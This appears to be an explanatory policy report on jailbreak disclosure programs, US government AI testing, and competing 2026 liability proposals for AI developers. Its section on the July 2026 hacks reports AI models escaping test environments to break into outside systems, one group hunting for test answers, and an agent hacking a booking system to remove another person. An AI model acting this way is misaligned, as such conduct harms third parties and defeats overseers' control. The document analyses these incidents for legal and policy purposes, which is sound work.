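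The plan would tie the government's response to the rating. A minor jailbreak might need only a patch, while more serious ones could lead to identity checks or the loss of public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defenses, which would still be useful once other models could give attackers the same help. The government's testers would have less reason than a developer to play down a jailbreak, but they might have other motives, as the suspicions on both sides in June showed. The government would therefore have to publish enough of its reasoning for others to check.

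### Reporting a jailbreak

A jailbreak can be rated only if its finder reports it. In July, Anthropic opened a jailbreak reporting program for Fable 5 on HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the program unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

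Anthropic's paid program for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks is far more restrictive than its cyber program. Participants can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's program has similar terms, and it is unclear whether either company lets participants warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made the cyber program more open because of government pressure, since biological, chemical and nuclear risks are at least as grave.

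If a finder publishes a working jailbreak for help with chemical weapons, a terrorist could use it before the developer can respond. That risk is a reason to keep the prompts and answers secret and to delay publication, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban on saying that the jailbreak existed. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty program, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

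Google has said that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Users can instead mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found no way to describe the technique behind an answer. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if a full fix takes months, an early report lets the developer watch for the technique in the meantime.

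They propose, in the longer term, an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, rate them by one standard, tell every affected developer at once and let the finder publish after a set delay. Participating companies would pay for the bounties. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same center.

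A clearinghouse would need very good security, because it would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks and one theft could expose many models at once. Jailbreaks also leak under the present system, however, because frustrated finders post them on X, where attackers can copy them immediately.

### The June 2 order and voluntary testing

Ten days before the government acted against Fable 5, President Trump ordered a system for testing models. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention jailbreaks. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

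Developers can give the government up to 30 days to preview such a model before they share it with other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. The preview is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as a significant change because the administration had not previously been directly involved in evaluating models before release.

The order tells officials to measure what a model can do, but to judge how serious a jailbreak is, they also need to know how hard the model is to jailbreak. Two models with the same hacking ability would both be covered, even if one took ten minutes to jailbreak and the other took months. Testers could use their early access to examine safeguards, but the order doesn't tell them to. It also created a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury, for flaws in ordinary software, but not one for flaws in the safeguards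 of AI models. For misuse, the order requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes it as a test of hacking abilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. It still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers outside the process therefore had no public standard to prepare for. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them, but the government could publish the level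 of jailbreak risk it will accept without revealing the questions.

On September 29, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an outside evaluator check their controls, and report to an independent committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Once the Forum considers its ratings ready to use, an outside evaluator could use them to judge whether a company had fixed its worst jailbreaks first.

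## Competing rules for who pays (2026)

The voluntary accord of September 2026 gives victims no legal basis to sue, so whether they recover their losses still depends mostly on state tort law. Lawmakers proposed opposing changes to that law throughout the year. Some wanted to protect developers from claims over other people's crimes. Others wanted developers to pay when they were careless about safeguards or the safeguards were defective, or to pay for serious harm even if they had been careful.

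### Shielding the developer

On March 20, the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. One was that Congress should stop states from penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Ted Cruz supported the recommendations, according to *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026).

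Supporters of a liability shield argue that the jailbreaker is guilty because he decided to commit a crime and deliberately bypassed safeguards, while the developer sold a product that millions of people use lawfully. If juries in fifty states could each second-guess those safeguards, a developer might block useful abilities to protect itself. According to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), the White House also argued that conflicting state laws would make the country less competitive.

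It is unclear how much the recommendation would change. "Penalize" might mean only fines, or it might include damages paid to victims. The White House also wanted states to keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers. Negligence law seems to qualify, since it applies to everyone, but Kraus warns that this phrase is ambiguous too. Read narrowly, the recommendation would block only state laws written specifically for AI, such as the first RAISE Act's clause on intervening human actors, and the hospital in the earlier example could still sue. Read broadly, it would end the hospital's case against the developer once the developer showed that a criminal had used the model.

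The broad version would resemble the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 federal law that protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. Under one of its exceptions, victims can still sue a gun maker that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on this exception to sue Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. The White House listed no exceptions for AI developers.

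The gun law also rules out a claim of defective design if somebody fired the gun deliberately while committing a crime. A similar rule for AI would block claims over weak safeguards when somebody deliberately misused a model to commit a crime, which is what the safeguards are meant to prevent. It would also be harder to justify for hosted models, which developers still control after release.

Tran points out that a chatbot's answer depends on both its design and what the user types, so it is hard to say where a developer's duty to design a safe product ends and liability for what users do begins. If a state required developers to monitor misuse and keep updating their safeguards, a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for its users' actions. Tran expects that states might retreat to narrow, specific requirements. Those would work badly against jailbreaks, because attackers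 keep finding new ones and a fixed list of precautions goes out of date.

Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, under which a developer would not have been responsible for a disaster if it had published detailed safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill that required independent audits.

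SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability only for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have owed its share of a $900 million loss but nothing for a $1.1 billion loss. The bill would also have rewarded publishing a plan more than having good safeguards. A developer with weak but well-documented safeguards might have qualified for the shield unless a court found the weakness reckless.

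Immunity can still be a useful incentive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes it as a "carrot" that lawmakers can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, which might encourage companies to be more open. The exchange would be fairer to the public if developers had to earn immunity, for instance by having outside testers confirm that their models resist known jailbreaks.

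In Congress, the RISE Act would create a much narrower liability shield, covering errors that arise when professionals use AI products in their work. The text on congress.wiki still allows claims over conduct outside professional use, so the bill would rarely protect the developer of a jailbroken chatbot.

### Paying for carelessness or a defect

In 2025, California passed AB 316, which bars defendants in civil cases over AI harms from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes.

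The law makes little difference to most jailbreak cases, because the developer wants to blame the attacker, not the model. It could matter when an attacker gives a jailbroken agent a vague instruction and the agent decides how to carry it out. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the hospital's network as a target without being told to.

A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would go further by letting victims sue over defective AI systems as they can over defective cars. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, victims could sue a developer for designing a system badly, for not warning of its dangers or for breaking an explicit promise about it, and could also bring a strict liability claim. A deployer could be liable for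 unauthorized modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. That would help people AI has already injured, but the law firm doubts it is fair to judge companies by rules that did not exist when they acted.

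Senator Marsha Blackburn took a similar approach in the Trump America AI Act, a draft she released two days before the White House's recommendations. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that the draft would treat a deployer who intentionally misused a product as if the deployer were its developer. If the developer and deployer both contributed to a harm, a victim could collect full damages from either.

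These bills are attractive because courts already know how to apply product liability. But it is hard to decide when a model is defective, since someone can jailbreak any model. Plaintiffs usually try to show that a safer design was available. FAR.AI's results could help them, because two of the four models it tested resisted attacks that repeatedly worked on the other two. Blackburn's draft would not require proof of a safer design if the model's design was "manifestly unreasonable", but most disputes would concern safeguards that stop some attackers and not others.

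The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a model bill for state legislatures that would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has altered the AI model both substantially and unforeseeably. This would reverse the rule in *Robinson*, the New York molding machine case, which protected the manufacturer even if it could have foreseen the alteration. Developers of open-weight models know that people will remove the refusals, so they would find it hard to use the bill's exception.

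### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the manufacturer was careful, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective.

To decide this, a court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. Developers openly say they expect jailbreaks, so a court could well treat them as foreseeable. It would then have to decide whether the public was entitled to expect stronger safeguards.

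Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness, which is close to what a jailbreaker does. The directive is much clearer than American law about the developer's most natural defense, which is to blame the jailbreaker.

The directive has large gaps, however. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers injury and damage to private property and data. If an attacker used a jailbroken model to lock a hospital's files, patients injured as a result could claim, but the hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its systems. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which may exclude some open-weight models.

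### The hacks of July 2026

Many of the year's liability proposals responded to harm that involved no jailbreak. In the best-known case, OpenAI was testing its models in July when they hacked Hugging Face. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and OpenAI later disclosed more breaches.

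Anthropic then disclosed a similar failure. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*, an outside partner had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organizations. Two of the organizations learned of this only when Anthropic called months later. Mondaq calls these breakouts "jailbreaks", although no user had talked a model out of its safeguards and no human attacker had directed the hacking.

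The hacks made developer liability more popular. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, White House adviser David Sacks and former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan all endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*. Sacks's view doesn't necessarily contradict the White House's recommendation, because a developer whose model hacks someone during its own test has no third party to blame.

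At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that developers should meet the same liability standards as other manufacturers. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" accord because companies could stop feeling bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

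### Strict liability

Weil, who had already argued for strict liability in 2024, used the Hugging Face hack to show why proving carelessness may be too hard. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. The law doesn't treat a model as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless. That could be hard because OpenAI had isolated the test, trained its models not to behave this way, and had a plausible reason to test them with fewer safeguards. Weil concludes that serious risk remained despite reasonable precautions, which is the usual reason for treating an activity as abnormally dangerous.

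The argument is somewhat weaker for jailbreaks because carelessness is easier to prove. Weil notes that developers can't verify whether a model is aligned, but they can measure how well it resists known attacks. Some risk remains even when a developer is careful, and under negligence law that developer doesn't pay for any resulting harm.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would not fill this gap. Weil describes their principle as making someone liable whenever an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. The developer would pay, even if it was careful, when neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed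 someone else. If he had no reason to expect this, the developer would have to pay under these bills. But if he had jailbroken the agent to make it hack the system, he would have intended the harm, and the developer would not be automatically liable.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposed a rule that would cover jailbreaks. A model's host and its user could both be strictly liable for harm caused by its use, and the victim could recover full damages from either. Judges and juries would not have to study the latest research to decide which safeguards were reasonable. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this kind of liability to physical harm, while hackers and scammers mostly cause financial losses or steal data. His rule also focuses on the host, so the developer of an open-weight model that somebody else runs might owe nothing.

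The Future of Life Institute's second model bill addresses both problems by statute. It classifies the training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, so the institute says courts would not have to extend the old doctrine. Developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models. For five years after releasing a model's parameters, a developer would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from altered copies. The bill exempts deployers and users, though an attacker would presumably still be liable under other laws.

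Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability applies here too, since a developer that must pay for crimes it could not reasonably have prevented may withhold useful abilities. Supporters can answer that the victims could not have prevented the crimes either, and developers can insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial in favor of suing AI companies, cites the law professor Bryan Choi's observation that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation, which survived.

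### One loss under four rules

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and does $500 million of damage. A jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to him, 30 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the deployer. The criminal has only $1 million, but both companies can pay. This table shows who pays, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Attacker | Developer | Deployer | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
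| Each pays only its own share | 1 | 150 | 100 | 251 |
| The law shields the developer | 1 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| Joint liability | 1 | 299 | 200 | 500 |
| Strict developer liability | 1 | 499 | 0 | 500 |

Under joint liability, victims can demand the whole $500 million from either company. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the two companies then split the attacker's unpaid $249 million in proportion to their fault, three to two.

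The shield looks even worse for victims if the developer offers its model directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because there would be no separate deployer. If the developer had half the fault, the shield would leave the victims with $1 million.

In some states, a defendant is jointly liable only if it bears most of the fault. A developer with 30 percent of the fault would then pay only its own $150 million. But the American Law Institute recommends an exception, which fits jailbreaks well, that makes a defendant liable for failing to protect someone against a particular kind of deliberate wrong also responsible for the wrongdoer's share. The developer could then owe its own $150 million plus the attacker's $250 million, less whatever the attacker or deployer paid toward that share.

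### What each rule does to safeguards

Suppose a new safeguard would cost the developer $4 million a year and cut the yearly chance of this attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying, but whether the developer would gain by buying it depends on the rule for who pays.

- **Own share only:** Without the safeguard, the developer is careless and expects to pay 2% × $150 million, or $3 million a year. With it, the developer is careful and owes nothing. Saving $3 million doesn't justify spending $4 million.
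- **Shield:** The developer owes nothing either way, so the safeguard saves it nothing.
- **Joint liability:** A careless developer expects to pay 2% × $299 million, or about $6 million a year. It buys the safeguard.
- **Strict liability:** The safeguard cuts the developer's expected payments by 1% × $499 million, or about $5 million a year. It buys the safeguard.

The first result is surprising, because a negligence rule is supposed to make developers take every worthwhile precaution. It fails here because the attacker is half at fault and can't pay, so the developer pays only part of the cost of its carelessness. This situation will be common in jailbreak cases.

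Strict liability also keeps financial pressure on a developer that has already taken reasonable care. That developer would still expect to pay about $5 million a year, compared with nothing under joint liability for carelessness.

If only developers are liable, deployers have less reason to choose a well-protected model or restrict the files an agent can reach. A liability shield for developers would leave deployers with more of the risk, and so more reason to take these precautions. Deployers could also demand better safeguards in their contracts with developers, although a small software firm has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

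These figures leave out other reasons to build safeguards, such as reputation and regulation. They also hold only if the developer can pay, which is why Weil would require insurance.

### How jurors divide the blame

The 50, 30 and 20 percent in the example would come from a jury, and jurors may not divide fault the way a lawyer expects. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, such as an AI system deleting a company's data, by dividing the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The jurors then divided the fault again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault.

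At first, 36 percent of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When they could no longer do so, they moved some of its blame to the victim or the user instead of the company in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. Some of these participants had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, blame still shifted toward the victim or user in 27 percent.

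One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. The second time, when blaming the AI was no longer an option, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to the user. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the AI. If each party paid only its own share of a $100,000 loss, the company would owe $30,000 instead of $40,000, and the victim would absorb $25,000.

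The researchers also explained rules such as joint liability to some participants and showed them what each verdict would cost. Few changed their findings enough to alter who had to pay. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the share of findings that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues think jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay, and they recommend joint liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care.

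The study is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. All four cases were accidents, and the researchers treated the developer and deployer as one company. The participants all had college degrees and didn't deliberate together the way a real jury would. An attacker would give jurors an obvious person to blame, so the companies' shares might be smaller than in an accident.

That could cost victims a lot under a rule that makes each party pay only its own share. If the jury in the $500 million example put 80 percent of the fault on the attacker, 12 percent on the developer and 8 percent on the deployer, victims would recover $101 million, the same amount as under a shield with the original percentages. Under joint liability, they would still recover everything, as long as the jury found either company partly at fault.

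### Where the proposals stand

Only two of the proposals below have become law. Nguyen and colleagues found that no American state had adopted strict liability for AI products.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendation | States could not penalize them for third parties' crimes | Recommendation to Congress |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Conditional shield for the largest disasters | Does not appear to have passed |
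| RISE Act | Shield for some errors in professional use | Introduced in the Senate |
| California AB 316 | Can't blame the AI's autonomy | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for defective systems | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trump America AI Act | Liable for carelessness and defects | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liable for hacking by agents | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue | Discussion draft |
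| Rhode Island and New York bills | Liable if no user or intermediary is to blame | Introduced, not enacted |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for defective products | Applies from December 9 |

Illinois chose audits over immunity. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Edinger (2026) explains in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* that the law requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices.

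Negotiators in Congress have shown more interest in overriding state laws than in shielding developers from claims over misuse. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House safety bill, so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict than it is.

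Federal bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A broad shield is therefore unlikely to pass soon. But the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes, so a federal liability law would probably need President Trump's signature. State laws don't need his signature, and Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster.
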